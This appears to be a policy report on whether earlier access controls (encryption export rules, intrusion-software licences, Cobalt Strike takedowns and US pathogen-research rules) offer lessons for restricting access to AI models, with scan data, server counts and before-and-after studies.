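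Two teams with some members in common measured how many servers were exposed. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan tested all web servers at public internet addresses daily to see which accepted export-grade RSA keys, the kind involved in FREAK. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues studied Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. In March 2015 they scanned the public address space and the million most popular domains, offering each server export-grade Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key.

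| Servers using encrypted web connections | Export-grade RSA, 3 March 2015 | Export-grade RSA, later scan | Export-grade Diffie-Hellman, March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | not reported |

Fifteen years after the export rules changed, more than a third of trusted servers still accepted a form of encryption that existed only because of the old rules. The later scan shows how easily many operators could have removed it earlier. Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys* reports that a team at Royal Holloway, University of London, found a similar fall, from around 26 per cent of all servers to under 10 per cent within a week. The most popular sites improved much less.

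Weak keys had also become easier to break. Adrian and colleagues believe the designers of the export-grade options meant them to be breakable only by the NSA. By 2015 their academic team could prepare an attack on each of the most common settings in a week, using idle university computers. It could then break a connection in about 70 seconds, and could have compromised connections to more than 7 per cent of the popular sites.

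The exposed users included people with no connection to the old dispute. On 10 March 2015 the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted export-grade RSA. That month an Australian state held an election partly online, and *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that one server involved was vulnerable to Logjam. One of the researchers had helped to discover the flaw and knew it could expose any online voter's session, but couldn't say so publicly while browser makers were still preparing a fix. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) counted more than a million mail servers using the 512-bit export setting.

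Some servers continued to support export-grade encryption for years. David Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1 per cent of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. In 2020 the voter registration sites of Florida and Pennsylvania were vulnerable to Logjam, according to *Security Survey and Analysis of Vote-by-Mail Systems* (2020). In 2024 the security group Shadowserver still maintained a regular report on servers that accept export-grade RSA, though by then it rated the severity as low.

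The scans measured exposure rather than theft, and an attacker also had to get between the user and the server to exploit it. Export controls are also not the only reason that old options survive. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared sites run by large hosting providers and found that 18 per cent of those with the newest, quantum-resistant encryption also accepted two obsolete versions of TLS. Operators keep old settings so that old devices can connect, and the settings they kept included a deliberately weak one introduced because of the export rules.

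### Evidence that the controls worked

Opponents of the controls often described them as highly effective. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by the civil-liberties coalition GILC, called them the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. Diffie and Landau, who also opposed the controls, judged that the policy had succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

Export controls on encryption could succeed even though strong products were on sale. They didn't have to deny any particular adversary a strong cipher, because keeping encryption uncommon left most traffic readable and made those who did encrypt easier to notice. An agency that intercepts communications on a large scale has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If almost nobody encrypts, an encrypted message stands out and the agency keeps it. If many people encrypt, even weakly, the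 agency can't tell which messages matter and runs out of room to store them.

Some of the readable traffic came from governments. Diffie and Landau note that most US interception was aimed at other countries rather than criminals, and that governments were sending more of their messages over commercial networks. A ministry that used ordinary office software got the same weak protection as any other customer.

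It is uncertain how much of this was due to the controls. Diffie and Landau themselves list other reasons why encryption spread slowly: it was hard to build into communication systems, it was expensive at the start, and it brought little benefit until nearly everybody had it. The National Research Council panel thought widespread use was inevitable in the long run, and recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. On that view, the controls could only delay the spread of encryption. Anyone with a scanner could measure part of the harm, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say what the agencies learned during the delay, so the benefits are mostly unknown.

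The attacks of 11 September 2001 came after the controls had been liberalised. In an updated version of their paper, Diffie and Landau write that there was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. A senator called for new controls a few weeks after the attacks, but found no support and gave up. Lifting the controls does not seem to have caused the disaster that could most obviously have been blamed on it, though one case can't show that the controls had been useless.

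Other evidence suggests that even governments cannot always make their own tools. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold equipment to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, and its owners rigged machines so that they could read the customers' messages. Diffie and Landau say of the market in general that a few companies supplied most of the states without their own cipher industry.

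Crypto AG's customers were well-resourced actors with the money and decades of time to build their own cipher machines, but they bought them from a supplier that was secretly working for the CIA. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, however, so the scheme largely missed the two most capable targets. The affair is also better evidence for supplying adversaries than for cutting them off, since the CIA could read the messages only as long as customers kept buying. A provider that monitors how its AI model is used has a similar reason to keep suspicious users, although it usually tells customers about the monitoring, whereas Crypto AG's customers did not know their messages were being read.

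### How far the comparison with AI goes

Swire's comparison is strongest on who loses access. The encryption rules created an awkward split between what people could use inside the United States and what they could share abroad. In 2026 an order about foreign nationals again led a company to withdraw a product from Americans. Swire suspects that this was deliberate and that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone". Diffie and Landau make a similar claim about the 1990s, and both claims are hard to prove. The legal definition of an export is also similar. Denning and Baugh (1999), in *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*, told companies that giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counted as an export, and Greenberg Traurig gave its clients the same warning in 2026.

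He also argues that cutting off allies harms Americans, because US banks and companies are connected to foreign ones, and an attacker can enter through the weaker partner. Encryption export controls exposed Americans in the same way but more directly, because an American company with a strong cipher still had to use a weak one when it exchanged messages with a foreign branch that had only the export version.

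AI also resembles encryption in that foreign suppliers can undercut export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such controls cannot stop the spread of the most capable AI, much as Hoffman's team argued about ciphers. While Congress was considering the 1999 survey, a bill before the U.S. Senate would have allowed exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products matched it. A similar test for AI would at least make officials ask whether a ban was withholding anything, but it would be harder to apply. A published cipher works equally well wherever someone programs it correctly, and it costs almost nothing to run. AI models differ in ability, need expensive computers, and may match a restricted model on one task but not another.

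The comparison also fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. Once Zimmermann's program was on the internet, no order could retrieve the copies, and the same is true of a model that people have downloaded. Publication also brought some legal protection. EFF, a US digital-rights group, says that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old limits on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who sued for the right to publish encryption code, won twice. But the precedent is less firm than campaigners would like, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never happened, and the new rules of 2000 ended the case.

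Officials in the 1990s could slow new sales of encryption but could not switch off the encryption people already had. A provider can shut off a hosted model in an evening, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the June 2026 order used export law for that purpose. Control over the withdrawn product is therefore much tighter for hosted AI than it was for encryption, and evasion depends more on the quality of substitutes than on smuggled copies.

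The largest difference is that encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that finds software flaws can also serve an attack. Keeping such a model from an attacker could prevent more harm than keeping a cipher from a smuggler, so the encryption record probably understates what a successful AI restriction could achieve. The controls on intrusion software that governments agreed to in 2013 are a closer match for AI restrictions.

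Export controls succeeded by keeping encryption rare, but that approach doesn't carry over to attacks that use AI. Encryption stayed rare partly because it is of little use until the person at the other end has it too. An attacker with a substitute model needs no cooperation from the victim. If one gang in a hundred finds a good enough replacement, that gang gets the full benefit even if the others find none.

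## The record of controls on hacking tools

Professional testers break into their clients' systems with much the same software that criminals use, so restricting it raises the dual-use problem more directly than restricting encryption did. Governments have tried to control who gets this software by requiring export licences. The maker of one popular tool, Cobalt Strike, vetted its buyers and later pursued pirated copies with help from Microsoft and the police.

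### Export licences for intrusion software

The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. In 2013 Britain and France responded by negotiating new controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 41 member states and coordinated export rules for arms and dual-use goods. The group cannot bind its members, which apply the controls through their own laws. One intended target, according to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck 2018), was the spying toolkit that Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold to police and intelligence agencies.

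The negotiators had to define "intrusion software" by what it does, and settled on software designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections that also either extracts data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They required licences for the systems that operate or communicate with intrusion software and for the technology used to develop it, but not for the software itself.

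The control on "technology" caused most of the trouble for researchers because it covered proofs of concept, which they often send when reporting a flaw to a software maker in another country. Security companies also complained that the definition included some of their own protective products, which alter running programs to guard them.

The US Commerce Department's 2015 draft rule went further and would have required licences for commercial testing products, and potentially for any exploit sent abroad or shared with a foreign national, with no exception for research. The department withdrew the draft after hundreds of objections, so American researchers were mostly describing harm they expected. Other members had already put the controls into force.

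### HP stays away, and Hacking Team gets a licence

Contestants at Pwn2Own win prizes by demonstrating attacks on phones and browsers. In 2015 HP's Zero Day Initiative sponsored the contest, bought every flaw shown and immediately passed the details to the companies that could fix it. That spring, organisers warned entrants that exploits were subject to export controls and advised them to consult lawyers, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*.

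HP then withdrew from that November's mobile contest in Japan. Jewel Timpe, who managed its threat research, told Threatpost that the company saw no clear way to get licences in time for the contest. HP's public statement, in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, gave the same reason. HP reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice, a figure Timpe would not confirm. Dragos Ruiu, who ran the contest, said the arrangement "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys".

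Timpe called HP's withdrawal a business and legal risk decision, so it was probably a case of over-compliance. HP still planned to take part in the next contest in Vancouver, because both Timpe and Ruiu found Canada's version of the rules much clearer than Japan's. The lack of clarity in Japan's rules seems to have influenced HP at least as much as the control itself.

The loss was also smaller than it first sounded. In his announcement, *PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, Ruiu (2015) said the competition would continue and asked for other backers. The Zero Day Initiative (2017), by then part of the security company Trend Micro, was holding its mobile contest in Tokyo again before Wassenaar's members agreed on exemptions for researchers in December 2017, so the exemptions can't explain the contest's return.

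The research group Citizen Lab had found evidence of Hacking Team's software in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* recounts how the campaign group alerted the Italian government in March 2014 and the responsible ministry then made the company seek approval for each export. Hacking Team appealed to its contacts in the government and security agencies, warning that the requirement could destroy it.

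EU-wide rules on exporting hacking tools took effect in January 2015. That April, the Italian government gave Hacking Team a global licence to sell to 46 countries without further approval. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Ethiopia among them. The company still had to report where its exports went, but it faced less supervision than it had before the new rules.

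A few months later intruders broke into Hacking Team's systems and exposed its customer list. Italy did not revoke the company's export licence until 2016, after the murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian student, had soured relations with Egypt. The ministry cited "changed political circumstances", according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. The company could still sell freely within the EU and apply for approval to sell to other countries one at a time. Its spokesman said it expected to get approvals, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016).

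The Italian government was willing to approve Hacking Team's sales, so the company did not need to evade the licensing system. Hacking Team had months to lobby and friends in office, while HP needed an answer within hours. The control still gave Italy a licence to revoke and a record of destinations. These two cases can't show how many spyware sales other governments refused or how many companies never applied for a licence.

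### Exemptions for people who fix things

The United States tried to narrow the controls in 2016 but could not persuade the other members. It partly succeeded in December 2017. The old text covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software, while the revised text covers software specially designed for its "command and control". The revised text also exempts technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting and fixing flaws) or for responding to a cyber incident. Moussouris, who advised the US delegation, explained in The Hill that the group wanted to avoid disrupting internet defences.

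These exemptions depend on purpose. A proof of concept needs no licence if it is sent to people who will repair the flaw, but the same file sent for another reason might need one. The exemptions do little harm to security, because a criminal sending an exploit to an accomplice would not apply for a licence anyway.

Researchers waited four years for the exemptions, which were still incomplete. Hinck doubted that they protected legitimate tools with other uses. More than four years after the exemptions were introduced, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, was still explaining how they applied in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022).

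### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

Cobalt Strike helps a tester who already has a foothold in a client's network imitate what a real intruder would do next. It installs a small program called Beacon on a computer, and Beacon runs commands sent from a server that the tester controls, known as a command-and-control server.

The maker of Cobalt Strike said in *Cobalt Strike response to use of its technology* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021) that it vetted everyone who "legitimately purchases" the product before selling to them. Criminals avoided this vetting by taking older versions, removing the licence checks and sharing the "cracked" copies.

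Britain's National Crime Agency dates the trade in pirated copies to the mid-2010s. Legal copies came with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use pirated ones. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft also saw groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies, which they found convenient even though they could have built their own tools.

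The sales restrictions also affected some defenders. A comment quoted in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) criticised Cobalt Strike's previous owner for making the tool less available to cybersecurity companies, which have to recognise it to protect their customers. Vetting may still have achieved something, since the pirated copies were mostly old versions, but it could only turn away people who asked to buy the tool.

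### Taking the servers down

On 31 March 2023 a US federal court allowed Microsoft, Fortra (the current owner of Cobalt Strike) and Health-ISAC (a body through which healthcare organisations share threat information) to seize internet domains and have hosting companies disconnect servers that ran cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. This cut attackers off from the computers they had infected. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) reports that the order also covered future takedowns. Microsoft expected criminals to try again and described the effort as "not one and done". Licensed testers could continue working because the action covered only illegal copies.

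In the last week of June 2024 the National Crime Agency led an international operation against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week the police and their partners had taken down 593 of them, or 86 per cent.

Early in 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent over two years. The company and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between spotting a server and taking it down was by then less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

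The 80 per cent refers to copies observed on a daily basis, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*. A daily count depends on how long servers last as well as on how many attackers set up:

servers online = new servers per day × average days online

Suppose attackers start 20 servers a day and each lasts 50 days, so 1,000 are online at any time. If takedowns cut the average life to ten days, the number online falls by 80 per cent, to 200, even though attackers start as many servers as before. These numbers are invented, but Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) found that Cobalt Strike servers stay online for much less time than servers for Viper, another tool for controlling infected computers.

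A count over a longer period is less sensitive to how long each server lasts. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, publishes such a count every six months. The table combines four editions of its *Botnet Threat Update*, covering January to June 2024, July to December 2024, July to December 2025 and January to June 2026. Sliver is a free, open-source testing tool that does a similar job to Cobalt Strike.

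| Malicious servers identified | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 15,226 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 14,248 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 13,720 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 17,258 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 21,425 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 14,952 |

Between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, the Cobalt Strike count fell by about a third. It rose in both of the half-years after the police operation. This doesn't contradict Fortra's figure of 80 per cent, because the periods and methods differ, but it suggests that a good part of that figure came from servers staying online for less time.

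Cobalt Strike's steepest fall came in 2026, when Sliver took first place. Spamhaus could not say whether disruption, a change of tactics or both had caused the fall. Sliver rose in that half-year by a little under half as much as Cobalt Strike fell. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a brief jump in December 2025 from the networks of one newly established organisation. That jump may have inflated the earlier count and made the fall look too steep.

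Over the period covered by the table, the two tools' combined count fell by 36 per cent, so Sliver did not fully replace Cobalt Strike. But the number of malicious servers of all types was almost the same at the end as at the start, so some attackers may have moved to other kinds of software. Bob Erdman, who leads research at Fortra, told ITPro that the company had expected attackers to change their methods, and that this "has proven to be true".

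Investigations of break-ins measure harm more directly than counts of servers do. Mandiant, a company that investigates intrusions, saw Cobalt Strike in more than a quarter of its cases in 2021 and in 2 per cent in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). This large drop is measured from two years before the court order, and better detection may also have driven attackers away. In 2022, Google published rules for detecting illicit copies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

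Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that the tool still accounted for about half of the offensive security tools the company detected in 2025, though its share was declining. The company warned that comparisons between years are imperfect because it keeps adding new detections.

Vetting by itself restricted only honest buyers, since people with pirated copies never had to pass it. Continued takedowns forced those who had never complied to replace servers every week or two or learn another tool. None of these figures shows how many attackers gave up, or whether those who did were mostly the less skilled.

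Takedowns also depend on conditions that don't always hold for Sliver or AI models. Fortra could rely on copyright claims, which would be harder to bring over software that anyone may use for free. A command-and-control server also has to communicate with infected computers over the internet, where investigators can find it, but an attacker can run an open-weight model on a private computer without exposing it to the internet.

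## Before-and-after studies of limits on pathogen research

The figures on Cobalt Strike cover attackers but not what defenders lost. The data on dangerous pathogen research cover defenders better than attackers, because scientists who study these organisms to develop vaccines, tests and treatments publish their results, while attacks are almost too rare to count.

### How the select agent rules work

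The United States keeps a list of "select agents", the bacteria, viruses and toxins that it considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them, and it must store them securely and accept inspections. Everyone who handles them must first pass a background check. Violating these rules can bring criminal penalties.

The rules began with a fraud that Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security*. In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture supplier. No law stopped him from owning them, but the supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris used false paperwork. He then called to complain that the vials hadn't arrived, and what he said about his planned experiments made the staff suspicious. Police recovered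 the vials unopened, and Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that designed the government's response, so he is partly describing his own work. Congress adopted the committee's framework in 1996. From April 1997, anyone who shipped or received one of 42 listed agents had to register. Congress also told officials to keep the agents available for legitimate research and teaching.

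A laboratory that already held an agent and never moved it did not have to register. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to several addresses, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, but the list it received was probably incomplete because of this exemption.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred certain people from having select agents at all. These included fugitives, people under indictment for serious crimes, and most nationals of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. A second law, in 2002, extended registration to possession and use and introduced the background checks. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had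 approval.

At first the same controls applied to every listed agent, which made work on the less dangerous ones needlessly hard. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous agents. A panel chose 13, and laboratories that hold them now need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing assessment of staff.

Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, was an early target of the new penalties after he kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, he faced prison and heavy fines and was left with a record that could end his hopes of a military career.

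### Fewer papers per dollar

Other scientists feared that the rules would hold back the research needed to defend against an attack. In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002, leaving out those the rules could not have affected, such as review articles. They used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list, as a comparison group. They then divided the number of papers by the research funding recorded in two databases of government grants.

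The first three columns below give their averages, as Morse reports them. The last column follows from the other two.

| Papers per $1 million of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper, after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (listed) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus (listed) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Dias's team described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research, based on comparing each listed pathogen with its own past. But papers on the unlisted bacterium also became about 1.5 times as expensive, and the rules can't have caused that. After dividing out that increase, we get a cost per paper about 3.7 times as high for anthrax and 1.5 times as high for Ebola.

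Even these smaller figures probably include more than the cost of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research being done, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. He adds that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The salary trend should have affected *Klebsiella* researchers too, so using them as the comparison group corrects for it, but not for a shift towards expensive animal studies.

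Funding for anthrax and Ebola research surged after the attacks, just as the rules tightened. New money pays for equipment and training before it produces papers, and nobody had a similar reason to increase funding for *Klebsiella* research. Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the funding.

The total number of papers on both listed pathogens rose. New scientists entered the field, but many soon left, a turnover not seen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees. The university's summary, CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), acknowledges that several predicted harms did not occur. There was no mass exodus of American scientists, and no small group of institutions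 became gatekeepers. The US Army collaborated with outsiders much more than before.

Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Rules on possession should have affected that research least. The decline may have been over-compliance, or foreign partners may have decided that any American anthrax project was too much trouble, but publication records can't show which.

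Interviews give a better idea of where the time and money went. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that researchers told Casman some work took twice as long because of paperwork, and that research money was paying for cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said that in 1998 she got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to begin training in a lower-security one. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from a German institute. The sample came from an American soldier killed by the virus. The Army's own additional rules caused some of this delay. Hensley accepted the regulations as "the price of doing business", while Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist at Louisiana State University, said it was becoming "grossly impossible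 to do meaningful research".

The illustrative model of access withdrawal leaves out losses like these because it assumes that vetted defenders lose nothing. In its example, vetting would bring no net gain if paperwork and delay removed about 29 per cent of the tool's advantage over its substitute for the defenders who kept access. After adjustment for the comparison group, anthrax researchers published almost three quarters fewer papers per dollar and Ebola researchers about a third fewer. Papers per dollar are only a rough guide to defenders' output, and the rules caused only part of the fall, but a burden of that size could cancel the benefit of a vetting scheme.

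### What the rules did to attackers

Dias's team counted papers, so their study can't show how much the rules improved security. The official records are only slightly more useful. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents, and Morse notes that none concerned a theft. Of 3,412 shipments, one went missing, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed it. There are no comparable figures from before the rules, and the records would not include a theft that nobody noticed.

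The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported that 18 people were denied access in 2024 after background checks. That number doesn't show whether any of the 18 meant harm, or how many dangerous people never applied. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of the scientists who bore the burden of the system still agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the background check as the most effective part.

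Critics of access rules can cite the anthrax letters, which the FBI concluded were sent by an Army scientist with authorised access to the bacteria. He died in 2008, before any trial, so no court tested that conclusion, and Morse writes only that the spores "presumably came from a federal laboratory facility". If the FBI was right, the deadliest use of a select agent in the United States since the rules began was by someone the rules would have allowed to work with it. The rules in force in 2001 mainly governed transfers between laboratories, so the case is a weak test of the stricter system that followed. But background checks do little to stop a trusted employee with no criminal record, and later rules for the most dangerous agents therefore include training in spotting insider threats.

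The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best case against the idea that determined attackers always find a way. It had plenty of money, some trained scientists and years to work, but when it tried to attack a district of Tokyo with anthrax in 1993, it failed. Studies of the cult suggest that it lacked both a dangerous strain and the skill to use one, though they don't show that a law kept the strain out of its hands.

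Aum's failure with biological weapons prevented one kind of attack but did not end the threat from the group. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

Aum is also hard to classify as a low-resource or well-resourced attacker, because it had money and patience but not enough skill. The effect of a restriction seems to depend on which resource the attacker lacks. Harris had no real laboratory, and a registration rule would probably have stopped him. Aum lacked a dangerous strain and the ability to use one, while the FBI's suspect already had everything the rules controlled.

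Germany, by contrast, passed no new biosecurity law after 2001. It continued to rely on older safety laws, one of which dates from 1900 and requires scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to have certain qualifications and a state licence. Comparing research costs in the two countries might separate the effect of the American rules from that of the funding boom, but Dias's team compared organisms rather than countries.

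### Pauses on riskier experiments

The select agent rules govern who may hold a pathogen. Other restrictions limit even approved scientists' "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters say this work helps predict outbreaks and design vaccines. Opponents worry that an altered pathogen could escape, or that someone could misuse the published results.

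If the danger is an accidental escape from a respectable laboratory, a rule that only respectable laboratories obey can still remove most of that danger. The critics' objection about who complies applies to deliberate misuse, where the dangerous people don't work in the laboratories that obey the rule.

The first pause was voluntary. In January 2012, after two teams had altered bird flu in ways that alarmed security officials, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year. It needed no enforcement because the leading teams had signed the agreement.

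In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had then made exceptions so that ten of them could continue. Five of the ten were on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS projects aimed to produce laboratory animals that could catch the disease, so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs on them.

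NIH ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with an extra round of review for the riskiest proposals, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. Nobody appears to have compared research before and after this pause, as Dias's team did for the select agent rules.

President Trump ordered a new halt to dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. That June, in a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended all other such work. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody research did not directly involve a pathogen.

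The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An independent body must review borderline proposals, within 90 days if possible. Scientists must declare in writing whether their own work falls under the ban. If they fail to recognise and report that a project has come under the ban, they can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

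Those terms encourage over-compliance because wrongly continuing a forbidden experiment may end a scientist's career, a greater loss than wrongly dropping a harmless one. Vague wording makes the problem worse, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that it worries even some supporters of tighter regulation. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice.

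In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director defended the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. The American Society for Microbiology replied that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

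Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance to research institutions. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still described the identified NIH projects as paused. The temporary halt had by then lasted about a year and a half, and the policy keeps it in force until both the guidance and the new review procedures exist.

The ban also leaves a large gap because it covers only federally funded research. The policy "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and left private research to a working group. A related rule on synthetic DNA has the same limit. From July 2027, it requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that meet its screening standard, which is meant to catch dangerous orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone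 else?* urges Congress to extend the requirement. Until Congress does, the rule will bind grant holders, whom their employers and funders already supervise, but not buyers without federal funding.

### Samples, knowledge and model files

Pathogen controls work as well as they do partly because samples are physical objects. Officials can register the building that holds a sample, put the sample behind three barriers and track its shipment. But living organisms multiply, so an inventory of them gives less assurance than an inventory of gold bars. Casman's interviewees had to record precise volumes when they moved material between containers in the same laboratory, and she called for "less absurd" paperwork.

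Knowledge is much harder to contain, because no inspector can retrieve a published method from the people who have read it. The 2026 policy largely reflects this. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, such as designing an organism in software, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. The funding ban applies once someone proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

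AI models fall on both sides of this divide. A hosted model is like a culture in a locked laboratory, which people may work with but not take home. An open-weight model is like a published method, except that it can also do some of the work. If a hosted model is stolen, it becomes like an open-weight one. The owner may not notice the theft, because the thief copies the file and leaves the original in place.

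The anthrax letters are a warning that an approved person can be the attacker, so AI providers that vet their users also need to monitor them after approval. Clearance delays like Hensley's, of six to nine months, are tolerable in a research programme that runs for decades, but they could use up most of an adaptation buffer while defenders wait for access to a model that finds software flaws.

The case of Aum suggests that restricting AI might do most good against groups that, like the cult, have money but lack know-how. A capable model can supply expert advice, which is one reason providers filter some questions about biology. But even a well-advised group would still need a dangerous organism, and the controls on samples would still apply. Computer security has no equivalent second barrier, since an attacker who gets working exploit code from a substitute model needs only a computer and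 a connection to the target.

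## Natural experiments in which users lost an AI service

If an attacker who loses one AI model needs only another to carry on, the effect of withdrawing access depends largely on how quickly people find replacements. Researchers have studied a few cases in which an AI service disappeared overnight or was available only in some countries, comparing people who lost it with similar people who kept it. The people studied are mostly programmers and scientists, so they resemble ordinary defenders more than attackers.

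### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, on the grounds that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train it. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, responded to the authority's concerns, and restored access four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

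Effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The first bracket removes lasting differences between Italian programmers and others. Subtracting the second removes anything that affected all the countries at once, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that without the ban, Italy would have changed in the same way as its neighbours.

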